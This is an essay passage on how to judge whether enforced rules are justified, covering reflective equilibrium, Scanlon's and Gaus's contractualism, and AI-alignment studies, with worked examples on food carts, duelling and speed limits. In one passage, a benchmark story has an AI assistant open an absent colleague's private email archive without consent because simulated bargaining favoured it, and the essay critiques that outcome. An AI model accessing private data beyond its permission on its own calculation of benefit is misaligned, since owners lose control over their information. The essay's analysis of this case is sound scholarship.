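Rawls tested an enforced rule, the Inquisition's punishment of heretics, against one of his principles. The principle was that nobody should deny one person's claim for the sake of another's without good evidence that satisfying the first would directly and substantially interfere with the second. The Inquisition defended the punishments by saying that heretics' teaching led other people to damnation. No evidence of the ordinary kind supported this, so Rawls concluded that the punishments were unjust without needing to question the inquisitors'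 motives.

### How much of the record can be a mistake?

Official decisions have a larger role in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory, set out in *Hard Cases* (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986). In what he called *constructive interpretation*, a judge looks for principles that fit past official decisions reasonably well. If several sets of principles fit, she chooses the one that gives those decisions the best moral justification.

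Imagine that over twenty years the council has fined the owners of some clean carts and many dirty ones, licensed food stalls for a Christmas market, closed two dirty restaurants, and refused the shopkeepers' request to keep out a supermarket. The principle that the council should protect existing shops fits the fines but not the supermarket decision, and it is hard to defend morally. The principle that anyone may sell food that is safe fits everything except the fines on clean carts. A judge who adopts it has to say those fines were mistakes.

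Dworkin allows this, but within limits. If a judge could dismiss any decision that didn't suit her, she could make any principle fit. So she has to show that her justification of the record, which treats some decisions as mistakes, is better than one that treats none, or different ones, as mistakes. She might argue that officials and the public have since abandoned the idea behind a decision, or that the decision was unfair by standards the community accepts elsewhere. She must also leave most of the record standing. If nearly everything the council had done in the square was to fine clean carts, a judge who called all those fines mistakes would be replacing the council's policy instead of interpreting it.

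Calling a decision a mistake also has limited consequences. A valid law stays in force, but the judge stops treating it as a guide to new cases. She might have to uphold a fine under the cart ban while refusing to extend the ban's reasoning to flower sellers.

These limits suit a judge, who has to respect decisions that other officials were entitled to make. They are less suitable for someone asking whether a rule is justified at all. In a slave-holding society, principles that fit most official decisions about runaways would have to permit slavery. Dworkin accepted that some legal systems might be too wicked for any decent interpretation to fit. Someone using reflective equilibrium can reject every official decision on record if her considered judgments and principles lead her to.

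### A formal model

How far someone may depart from her starting point is also a central question for Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, who turned the method into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts, and C₀ are the ones she started with. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Each combination of commitments and theory receives a score:

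Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C | C₀)

- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person has not accepted.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
- *Faithfulness* falls when the person drops or denies her initial commitments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

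The three weights add up to 1. The program alternates between finding the best theory for the current commitments and finding the best commitments for the current theory, until neither step changes anything. The score never falls, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always ends.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with two rival principles and five other sentences. They leave the sentences abstract, but all of them could be about the town. Under the *danger principle*, the council may stop people selling food if and only if the food is dangerous. Under the *shop principle*, it may stop anyone who takes trade from existing shops.

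| Judgment | Danger principle | Shop principle |
|---|---|---|
| The council may close a dirty shop | Implies it | Silent |
| The council must let clean carts trade | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| The council may stop a dirty cart | Implies it | Implies it |
| The council may keep out a cheap, clean bakery | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| The council may turn away a clothes market | Silent | Implies it |

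Suppose a resident accepts the shop principle, but also thinks that the council may close dirty shops, may stop dirty carts and must let clean carts trade. Her views are inconsistent. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she gives up the shop principle and adopts the danger principle, which implies her other three judgments. She also forms a new judgment, that the council may not keep out the bakery. A resident who started with all five judgments in the table and neither principle could end up with either principle, and in the simulation the choice between them is random.

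Of 500 runs from random starting points, 95 per cent ended with the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, 88 per cent of runs reached the highest score.

Philosophers have long debated whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In this model, the answer depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set it. If an onlooker entered each fine as an initial commitment and gave faithfulness nearly all the weight, she would be treating sanctions almost as ground truth. Her initial commitments would not affect which states score highest if she gave faithfulness no weight.

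The model represents only narrow equilibrium and gives all commitments equal weight. The researchers suggest that a later version could include background theories and weight commitments differently. An onlooker could then give less weight to a judgment that might be self-interested, instead of either counting it fully or excluding it.

### Uses in training language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers of language models already follow something like the wide version of the method. The text a model first learns from resembles a mass of unfiltered moral opinion. Developers then train the model on people's rankings of its answers, which Brophy compares to considered judgments. Some also use a written list of principles, called a constitution, which Brophy compares mainly to background theories. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour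 are looking for cases that upset the equilibrium.

Brophy mainly criticises developers for tending to treat the constitution as fixed. In reflective equilibrium, a troubling case can be a reason to change the principles as well as the model's behaviour. He also admits that the comparison is loose, since the designers do any reflecting and often aim more for safe behaviour than for justified belief. The comparison between rankings and considered judgments is weaker still. A paid rater who follows a company's guidelines is applying someone else's principles, much like an inspector enforcing the ban, so her ranking is poor evidence that the guidelines are right.

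Newer work could make principles easier to revise. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to follow principles it has not seen before, including in new subject areas, without further training for each one. Developers could write a principle, see how the model applies it in many cases, and rewrite it the same day. The researchers say this supports the pursuit of reflective equilibrium. It would help people find conflicts between a principle and their judgments about cases, but they would still have to decide which to revise.

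*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against treating optimisation as reflective equilibrium. An optimiser looks for the best solution to a problem already specified, whereas a person reflecting may change her mind about what she is looking for. The warning also applies to the formal model, because the person in it can revise any commitment but cannot reconsider the weights.

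### Does the method return people's prejudices?

The most common objection to reflective equilibrium is that making prejudices consistent doesn't justify them. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs people start out confident in are credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2010 that someone might judge, calmly and with nothing to gain, that people ought to kill at random. Rawls's conditions concern how a person judges, not what she concludes, so they seem to allow this judgment.

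The problem can arise in the formal model because the example with two principles is symmetrical. A resident who starts by thinking that the council may close dirty shops, may stop dirty carts and must let clean carts trade ends up with the danger principle. By the same steps, a resident who starts by thinking that the council may stop dirty carts, keep out the bakery and turn away the clothes market ends up with the shop principle, and also comes to believe that the council may stop clean carts. Both residents are in perfect equilibrium, and nothing in the model favours either.

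Research on language models suggests when making beliefs more coherent will also make them more accurate. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 100 school mathematics problems. In each of 40 rounds, it used some of its own answers as examples and answered the remaining problems again, with no feedback on which answers were right. In the best version of the experiment, its average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent. But in early trials, when the model relied only on its latest answers, it sometimes settled on coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues also proved an accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the starting model already closely approximates the source of the correct answers.

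These were mathematics problems, and moral questions have no agreed answers to check against. Still, the result supports a limited version of Brandt's complaint. Making judgments cohere can correct scattered errors if most of the judgments are sound, but it may reinforce errors that all favor the same conclusion, as a slave-owner's errors about slavery did.

Defenders reply that the objection works mainly against the narrow version. Rawls's filter should exclude a slave-owner's judgments about slavery, because he profits from slavery. If he appealed to a theory that some races were fit only to serve, Daniels would ask what supported the theory apart from the wish to keep slaves. In the town, a resident with no stake in the ban may think that migrants should not run carts because their food is dirty, but laboratory tests could show her that it isn't. Evidence about how she came to believe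 this may also count against the belief, including evidence that power produced it, as in Williams's principle.

Peter Singer's version of the objection is harder to answer. He argued in 2005 that many moral intuitions are emotional responses that evolved in conditions that no longer exist. People object more to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else, and Singer suggests that this is because our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by throwing a switch. A defender of wide equilibrium can accept this as a background theory and revise her judgments to fit it. Singer replied that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to empty. Scanlon answers that under this method no one may declare a class of judgments beyond question in advance. That is a real restriction, but it does not determine which of two conflicting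 views a person should give up.

Reflection alone may not remove a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Someone who knows this can at least go through her cases again in a different order.

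A prejudice that rests on no factual claim is the most likely to survive reflective equilibrium. Suppose the resident accepts the laboratory results but says that the square belongs to people whose families have always lived there. She would have to reconcile this with her other judgments, perhaps that she was entitled to open a shop when she moved to another town for a few years. Most people would feel the conflict and drop the prejudice. But she could instead decide that she had no right to open the shop, and the method would not show that she had made a mistake.

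Her neighbours may also reach different conclusions by the same method. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. A resident whose equilibrium includes the ban may have justified it to herself without giving the cart sellers any reason to accept it.

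## Testing an enforced rule by whether it could be justified to everyone under it

The cart sellers have to live under the ban too, so an onlooker can also ask whether anyone could justify it to them. Contractualists hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects could not reasonably reject it, or would agree to it under fair conditions. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version of this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

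Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why Scanlon asks whether people could reasonably reject a rule, rather than whether they actually accept it. Some people think their own interests matter less than other people's, and do not object even when others treat them badly. If actual acceptance were the test, it would be right to mistreat them, but under Scanlon's test it is still wrong because they *could* reasonably reject the treatment, whether or not they do.

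### Scanlon's test, step by step

1. List the principles that could govern a kind of situation, including one that permits the act and one that forbids it.
2. Imagine people generally adopting each principle, and work out what life would be like for someone in each position. Scanlon calls these lives *standpoints*. In Suikkanen's example, an act mildly amuses the person who does it and does trivial harm to the victim. If everyone may do it, some people will suffer it again and again, which is a serious burden.
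3. State the objections to each principle from each standpoint. People may object only on their own behalf, and only for *generic* reasons, which anyone in their position would have whatever their particular tastes. They may not object that the principle lets others wrong them, because the test is supposed to establish what is wrong.
4. Find the strongest objection to each principle and compare them. Nobody can reasonably reject the principle whose strongest objection is the weakest, since someone would have a stronger objection to any alternative.
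5. If two principles tie, prefer the one to which fewer people could make that objection. If they still tie, compare the next most serious objections.

People can object to a rule on grounds other than their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If a rule lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else can object that it treats race as a good reason for an exemption. They can object even if they would prefer that nobody walked there.

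### Four rules for the square

Suppose the town could ban carts, have no rule about them, admit any cart that passes the same inspection as shops, or auction ten licences. The table gives the objection to each option from four standpoints, with an assumed weight for each objection.

| Rule | Cart sellers | Shopkeepers | Customers | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Lose their living (severe) | None | Dearer lunches (slight) | None |
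| No rule | Lose trade to dirtier, cheaper carts (slight) | Lose trade (moderate) | Risk serious illness (severe) | Noise and blocked pavements (moderate) |
| Inspections | Pay for sinks and checks (slight) | Lose trade (moderate) | Small risk of illness (slight) | Some noise (slight) |
| Ten licences | Those outbid lose their living (severe) | Lose a little trade (slight) | Dearer lunches (slight) | Some noise (slight) |

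Inspections pass this test because the strongest objection to them is that a shopkeeper loses some trade, while each of the other rules faces a severe objection from someone.

Different facts could change the result. If sellers could earn as much from pitches two streets away, their objection to the ban would be slight and the ban would pass the test. If inspections would force some shops to close, the owners' objection to inspections would be as severe as the sellers' objection to the ban. The number of people on each side would then matter, so if three shopkeepers would lose their living under inspections and twelve sellers under the ban, inspections would still be preferable.

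The shopkeepers' objection also depends on what else they are entitled to. Scanlon allows people to hold some principles fixed while they examine another. If the town lets a supermarket open and take trade from the shops, the shopkeepers can hardly claim to be entitled to their customers. They could ask the town to reconsider that principle as well, but then they would have to hold others fixed.

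The number of people who object matters only in a tie. If 3,000 residents would each find the square slightly less pretty with carts in it, their objections do not combine to outweigh a seller's loss of her living. Many people find this appealing when a majority would benefit slightly by ruining someone. It is harder to accept when the one person's loss is only a little greater than the loss to each of the many, and critics of Scanlon have raised such cases against him.

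### What enforcement costs people

The table assumes that people obey. A seller who obeys the ban loses her trade, which is a burden of *compliance*. Enforcing a rule imposes further burdens, such as fines that people cannot pay, jail for missing a court date, and mistaken punishment. Enforcement can also burden people who obey the rule. For example, inspectors might stop a migrant seller every morning to check a cart that has always passed.

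People who break a rule have a weaker objection to being punished, because they could have avoided the punishment. Scanlon thinks a fair opportunity to avoid a burden matters a good deal. But it does not justify every penalty. For example, a seller who skipped one inspection could still object to losing her home.

The onlooker can therefore run the test a second time, holding the inspection rule fixed and comparing ways of enforcing it. If nobody enforces it, customers may fall seriously ill. If inspectors issue a warning and then a modest fine, with a right of appeal, the strongest objection comes from a seller who occasionally pays a fine she did not deserve. If the council charges heavy fines, adds fees for late payment and jails people who fall behind, a poor seller has a serious objection. The modest scheme passes, but a council that uses the harsh one is enforcing a justified rule in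 a way that people could reasonably reject.

The woman in Ferguson who went to jail over a single parking offence could reasonably reject the way the city treated her, but it would be much harder for her to reasonably reject parking rules.

Uneven enforcement can fail the test even when every fine is correct. If inspectors ignore dirty carts that belong to long-established locals, migrants can make the same objection as the people kept off the lawn. Fining the locals too would answer this objection, although the migrants would still have to pay their fines.

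Sometimes the burdens of enforcement are a reason not to enforce a rule at all. Perhaps everyone has good reason to wash their hands before cooking for guests. But officials could enforce this only by watching people in their kitchens, and almost anyone could reasonably reject that.

### Why the council's motives matter less

In the probabilistic approach, a fine is evidence that the ban is justified, though weaker evidence if the council profits from it. An onlooker applying Scanlon's test instead treats the fine as a burden on the seller and asks whether there are good enough reasons for it. To answer, she needs to know about rents, illness and the price of sinks. She could apply the test even to a rule that nobody had ever enforced.

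Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions do not directly determine whether an act is permissible. In one of his examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, though the drug will also kill him. Most people think the doctor may give him the drug, whatever her intention. Similarly, a council may close a cart that is poisoning people even if it only wants the money.

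Scanlon grants that intentions have "predictive significance", because they help to show what someone will do next. The council's profit is therefore relevant to the test. If councils are generally allowed to keep the fines they impose, many will fine people too often, and those people can object to the arrangement. They would be objecting to who receives the money, not to the inspection rule.

The onlooker may also need the probabilistic approach to establish facts that the test depends on, such as how dangerous the carts are.

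### Gaus on who may demand and who may blame

People constantly tell one another what to do and resent those who refuse. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus asks what gives them the standing to do this if everyone is free and equal. He answers that blaming someone for breaking a rule makes sense only if she had sufficient reason to follow it and could have seen this with a fair amount of thought. Otherwise, he argues, the person blaming her is merely trying to get his way.

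This leads to a test of *public justification*, in which a rule has authority only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason to endorse it. Gaus imagines people who reason reasonably well from their own values and beliefs. Each of them ranks the possible rules, along with the option of having no rule, which would leave everyone free to act as they like without blame. A rule fails if anyone ranks it below having no rule, or if everyone ranks it below the same alternative. Several rules usually remain, and people cannot choose between them by reasoning alone. Gaus thinks that a society settles on one over the course of its history, and that people then have reason to follow it even if they would have preferred another.

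*Contractualism*, a post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives a similar formula, under which an act is wrong if it violates norms that "each member of the moral community has sufficient reason to accept". The post presents this as a small but consequential change to Scanlon's definition.

Scanlon compares the seller's loss with the shopkeeper's, and whoever has the weaker objection has to withdraw it. Gaus instead asks each person to compare the rule with no rule, by her own standards, and gives each of them a veto, so nobody's objection can be outweighed by someone else's. He also admits reasons that Scanlon would exclude as not generic, such as religious ones, and people may endorse the same rule for different reasons.

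The ban on carts fails both tests, since a seller who would lose her living is better off with no rule. Inspections probably pass both, since an honest seller might welcome them because customers would trust her food more. But a seller might believe, after careful thought, that nobody should ever need official permission to trade, and prefer the risks of having no rule. Her objection is weak under Scanlon's test compared with that of a customer who might be poisoned, but under Gaus's test she seems able to block the rule for everyone. Critics complain that Gaus's test makes rules too easy to defeat and favours whoever does well without them. A defender can reply that few people would prefer no rule if they considered everything others could then do to them.

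Gaus's test also applies to informal sanctions. If the seller has no sufficient reason to accept the ban, then in Gaus's view a shopkeeper has no standing to blame her for breaking it, for example by calling her a cheat. He can still report her to the council, and she may pay the fine.

### Cheaper stand-ins for agreement

Nobody can gather everyone affected by every decision and wait for them to agree. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should estimate what people would agree to, and spend more effort on the estimate when the case is unusual and the stakes are high. A system could simulate a negotiation among the people affected, which they call *virtual bargaining*. It could predict what would happen if everyone acted as though a certain rule existed, or as though it didn't. It could also apply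 a rule that came out of earlier negotiations, which takes the least effort.

They illustrate the idea with a town that forbids noise after ten at night. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the rule that night serves nobody. The rule was an easy way to approximate what the neighbours would agree to, and in this case their actual agreement is known.

To make the proposal precise, the researchers borrow a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The mutual benefit of an arrangement *x* for *N* people is

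Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

where each Δu is what one person gains compared with having no agreement. The system should choose the method of reasoning with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the cost of using it.

Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 stories about AI agents deciding whether to break a rule. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In half of the stories, breaking the rule would do minor harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. In the other half, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker's side. When told to follow simple rules, the models wrote little and did well on the stories where only one side benefited, but poorly on those where everyone did. When told to simulate a bargain, they were nearly always right but wrote the most. When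 told to choose between the two methods, they fell in between on both accuracy and length.

An answer counts as "right" here if it matched the researchers' label for the story, which they based on mutual benefit. The virtual bargaining instructions told the models to look for mutual benefit, so high scores are unsurprising. The experiment shows that models can follow the method and can often tell when a case calls for it, but it doesn't show that the method's answers are morally correct.

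One story shows how simulated bargaining can give a different answer from Scanlon's test. An AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and unreachable. Retrieving it would secure bonuses and two years of work for the whole team. DeepSeek R1 refused when it followed rules and retrieved the email when it simulated a bargain, which was the researchers' answer. But the instructions told the imaginary bargainers that their decision need not set a precedent, whereas Scanlon asks what life would be like if people generally adopted the principle. If assistants could open private archives whenever they calculated that the owner would benefit, nobody could rely on their archive staying private, which gives Chloe and everyone else a stronger objection. Levine and colleagues note that someone could replace mutual benefit with Scanlon's standard and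 keep much of their approach.

### Where the bargaining starts

The formula measures gains from a starting point, which enforcement can determine. Suppose that cart selling would earn the sellers 100 a day and cost the shopkeepers 60, and that the sellers can agree to pay the shopkeepers a daily sum. If the ban is in force, both groups start from zero. The sellers gain 100 minus the payment, and the shopkeepers gain the payment minus 60. The product of these gains is greatest when the payment is 80, which gives each group a gain of 20. If the sellers are already free to trade, they start with their 100, and no payment could make both groups better off, so they pay nothing. The ban therefore moves 80 a day from sellers to shopkeepers, even though no one has shown that it is justified.

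Two commentaries on a companion theory, which applies the same idea to human moral thinking, make related criticisms. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a full theory must address both what people would agree to given their bargaining power and whether existing distributions of resources and power are just. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates contractualism with *contractarianism*, the view that morality consists of bargains among self-interested people. They think it needs standards of fairness for dealings between unequal parties. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* that they have used the commentaries to revise the theory.

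Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, stay closer to Scanlon. Their method scores how strongly an action affects each value of each person involved. It discards effects below a threshold and turns each remaining effect into a separate argument for or against the action. The strongest argument wins, however many weaker ones oppose it.

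Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give the example of a household robot that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's autonomy a weight of 2, so the robot keeps quiet. The smoker's consent to disclosure would be an undercutting defeater of the kind Pollock described, because the privacy argument would no longer apply but the consent would not itself be an argument for telling. They have not yet tested the method in an experiment, and they acknowledge that people could exaggerate their weights to get their way.

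### Agents that protect the worst-off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, wanted artificial agents to learn norms without simply copying a group's existing behaviour, which might be unethical. They based their agents, called RAWL·E, on John Rawls's *maximin* principle, which favours whatever makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

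Four agents gather berries on a grid. Their health falls with every step and rises a little when they eat, and they can throw berries to one another. In one version each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more than others. An agent's well-being depends on its health and the berries it carries. After every action, a RAWL·E agent adds 0.4 to its own reward if the lowest well-being in the group has risen, and subtracts 0.4 if the agent could have raised it but did not. The agent imposes these sanctions on itself, regardless of what the group punishes.

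The program counts a behaviour as a norm when nine in ten agents adopt it. RAWL·E agents developed more norms of sharing than ordinary agents. One was that an agent in good health with a fair number of berries throws one to a neighbour with low well-being. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of the allotment version.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, where 0 is equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
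| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the difference in survival was tiny. The researchers rewarded RAWL·E agents for raising the lowest well-being, so its rise is unsurprising. The increase in total well-being is more interesting, because helping the worst-off could have lowered the total. However, RAWL·E agents also received a smaller reward than ordinary agents for eating a berry (0.8 against 1.0) and the same reward for throwing one, which may explain some of the extra sharing.

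These agents avoid treating whatever a group enforces as right, but only because the researchers chose maximin for them. That choice still needs defending, and maximin can conflict with Scanlon's test. *Bounded Morality* (2026) largely equates the two, representing contractualism by the total welfare over time of whoever has least. Suppose a resident with a painful illness has a welfare of 10 under the ban and 9 with carts outside her window, while a seller has 20 under the ban and 60 without it. Maximin favours the ban because the resident is worst off either way and does slightly better under it. Scanlon's test compares what each rule does to people, and the seller's loss of 40 under the ban is a far stronger objection than the resident's loss of 1 without it, even if her illness gives her loss some extra weight.

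### Does "reasonable" assume the answer?

A utilitarian, who thinks the right rule is the one with the greatest total benefit, could say that rejecting that rule is unreasonable. Scanlon thinks someone who would bear a heavy burden under it can reasonably reject it. Each seems to build a moral theory into the word "reasonable" and then derive the same theory from it. Scanlon's theory depends heavily on the word. As Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, even well-being matters in the theory because a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave his well-being no weight.

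Scanlon partly answers this by restricting what people may cite. The seller may not object that the ban violates her rights, and the shopkeeper may not object that carts steal his customers. They have to describe their burdens without assuming who is in the right. The onlooker must then judge which burden is heavier, a moral judgment that the test does not supply. But this is often easier than the original question, because people who disagree about the ban may still agree that losing one's livelihood is worse than losing some lunchtime trade. Where they don't agree, the onlooker must rely on her considered judgments.

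Other critics call the test redundant. If the ban is wrong because the seller loses her living, imagining an agreement seems to add nothing. But the test affects which considerations count. Under it, the council cannot defend the ban by adding up thousands of slight preferences for a tidier square, which a utilitarian would allow.

### Imagined agreement and real consent

Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a seller never agreed to inspections, the council cannot hold her to them by saying she would have agreed.

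This is not a serious problem for Scanlon. In his theory, the seller should accept inspections because dirty food makes people ill and checks are a small burden to her, whether or not she has agreed to them. Imagining an agreement is a way of finding and comparing such reasons. If she signed an agreement to a bad rule out of modesty or fear, her signature would not justify the rule.

Some acts do require real consent, such as surgery or reading someone's private letters. Scanlon's test can explain this too, since people could reasonably reject a principle that let others guess at their consent when they could ask. In Levine and colleagues' stories about private files, the owners were unreachable. The cart sellers are in the square every morning, so a council that simulated their views instead of asking could not give that excuse. Levine and colleagues recommend actual negotiation for new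 situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and mention citizens' assemblies as one way to negotiate.

### Simulated people and the rules they learned from

People are poor at imagining the views of those they disagree with. Mullen and Bauman cite research showing that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how far others will agree, and that they may still misunderstand the other side afterwards. A councillor who imagines bargaining with cart sellers will probably overestimate how readily they would agree.

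A language model has no stall or council seat to protect, but it learned how people talk from text written under existing rules. If officials wrote most of the text about the ban on cart sellers, a simulated seller may express the officials' view of it. If sellers gave up complaining years ago, she may sound resigned. In either case, her agreement would have the fault that Bernard Williams identified, because the power that enforces the ban helped to produce it. The experiment by Levine and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because its stories stated what each party stood to gain or lose.

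The argumentation framework has a related weakness. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues write that people cannot reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values, and they expect that designers will usually set the weights or infer them from context. If an enslaved person had learned to place no value on her own freedom, the method would discard any objection based on that freedom before the comparison began. Scanlon replaced actual rejection with reasonable rejection to protect people like her.

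A partial remedy is to ask a simulation what burdens a rule creates instead of whether the parties accept it. An onlooker can check claims about lost income or the distance to the next pitch. The need to earn a living is a generic reason, so a seller has it even if she has stopped insisting on it. The onlooker can also run the simulation twice, starting once with the ban in force and once without it, to see whether the starting point changes the result. Neither step will reveal a burden that appears in no text or record, such as what it is like for a seller to have inspectors search her cart in front of her children, so someone still has to ask the sellers in the square.

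## Cases in which the methods disagree

The ban on food carts did badly under every method. The methods disagree about some other rules, because people can enforce a bad rule with nothing to gain from it, or a good rule out of greed.

### Duelling

Before the Civil War, a gentleman in the American South could challenge anyone who insulted him to a duel. If the other man refused, the challenger could "post" him, or publicly declare him a coward. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) identifies 56 US senators who took part in at least one such dispute, about a fifth of senators from states that tolerated duelling. A writer in 1836 estimated that one duellist in 14 died.

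An observer who discounts sanctions only when the sanctioner profits will find the duelling code well supported. The neighbours who shunned someone for refusing a duel made no money from it. They also lived under the same code, and because duelling pistols were too inaccurate for skill to matter much, they faced about the same risk as anyone else if challenged. If each shunning favours the code by 4 to 1, as a disinterested council's fine did for the ban, ten independent shunnings together favour it by about a million to one.

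But people also punish to protect their reputations. In one of the experiments in Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, participants at a wine tasting had to decide whether to agree with a group verdict that they had reason to doubt. Those who gave in to the pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. The researchers argue that people do this to make their own conformity look sincere, and another of their experiments found that it works. A gentleman who privately thought duelling was foolish could have shunned refusers for the same reason. (Observers are not always fooled. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, note that audiences are often alert to this motive.)

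Suppose there is an even chance that gentlemen would shun refusers to protect their own reputations, whether or not the code was justified. Ten shunnings then count only about 1.2 to 1 in the code's favour, like ten fines from a council that may fine everybody. An observer who takes this motive into account learns almost nothing from the shunning, but she still has no evidence *against* the code.

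Reflective equilibrium can supply grounds for rejecting the duelling code. Most people today would judge that a duel cannot show who was telling the truth, and that nobody should have to risk death to keep a career. A principle that fits those judgments will rule out the code. A Southern gentleman might have reached a different equilibrium, in which his views on honour, courage and cowardice supported one another. Rawls's conditions would exclude many of his judgments, since he could lose his standing by defending someone who refused a duel. But his remaining judgments might still not lead him to reject duelling.

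On the contractualist test, the strongest objection to the duelling code comes from a man who must choose between disgrace and a real chance of being killed. The best reply to him draws on a model by Ahn and colleagues, in which two rivals in a public contest, such as an election, each decide how much to libel the other. A libelled man can issue a challenge, and a duel cancels part of the damage to both reputations. The risk of a challenge reduces libel, and moderately deadly weapons can deter it without killing many people. Ahn and colleagues conclude that duelling may have been efficient in the South, where courts were weak. If so, a gentleman might have expected to gain from the code and accepted it in advance.

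However, the model treats personal attacks as distortions of the truth, and a duel threatens honest critics as much as liars. According to the National Park Service's *Hamilton-Burr Duel*, Alexander Hamilton refused to apologise to Aaron Burr in 1804 because he had meant what he said, and Burr killed him. Voters who needed to hear honest criticism could object to the code, as could duellists' families. An insulted man's objection to losing the right to duel would be much weaker than theirs if he could get a retraction or go to court, but closer in strength if he could do neither. Letting men refuse a duel without disgrace would meet the strongest objection, but in the model it would also remove much of the deterrent.

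### Speed limits that raise money

Police have often enforced speed limits to raise revenue. *Political Economy at Any Speed*, a study of traffic stops in 350 Massachusetts municipalities, found that drivers were more likely to be fined, and paid larger fines, where local property tax revenue was lower. A ticket from a town with low property tax revenue is therefore weak evidence that the town's speed limit is justified.

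Makowsky and Stratmann (2011), in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, used town budget shortfalls to test whether tickets make roads safer. Comparing towns directly can make tickets look useless, because police are stricter where accidents are common. A budget shortfall gives police a reason to write more tickets that is unrelated to how dangerous the roads are, so if accidents then fall, the tickets are probably the cause. They found that shortfalls led to more tickets and that more tickets made the roads safer. Their method assumes that a shortfall does not reduce accidents in some other way, for example because people drive less during a recession.

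Because the towns needed money, each ticket was weaker evidence that the speed limit was justified, but that need also gave researchers a way to get much better evidence. An observer who only discounted the tickets would have been left with her prior belief, and one who took the towns' greed as proof that speed limits existed only to raise money would have been wrong.

The other two methods also support speed limits. Limits delay drivers by a few minutes but save some pedestrians' lives, and few people's considered judgments would favour the drivers. Drivers could still reasonably reject some limits, such as a limit of 20 miles an hour that a town sets on an empty, straight road to catch strangers. They could also object to a fine that the town raised only because its tax revenue had fallen.

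### Dress codes and harmless berries

A rule that men must wear ties has no obvious purpose, and people's disapproval of those who break it is poor evidence of a hidden one. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much everyday enforcement happens simply because familiar behaviour makes people feel good and therefore friendly, while unfamiliar behaviour does the opposite. If that is right, people would frown at a man without a tie whether or not the rule had a purpose.

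Pointless rules may still do some good indirectly. In 2022 Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, simulated groups of eight agents gathering berries worth four points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred time-steps after an agent ate one, every later berry became worth only one point to it. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

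- With no rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the berry that caused it.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others. Any of them could then zap it, which cost the target 35 points and earned the punisher 15, so the group lost 20.
- With a second taboo, agents also changed colour after eating a certain harmless berry, and the others could punish them in the same way.

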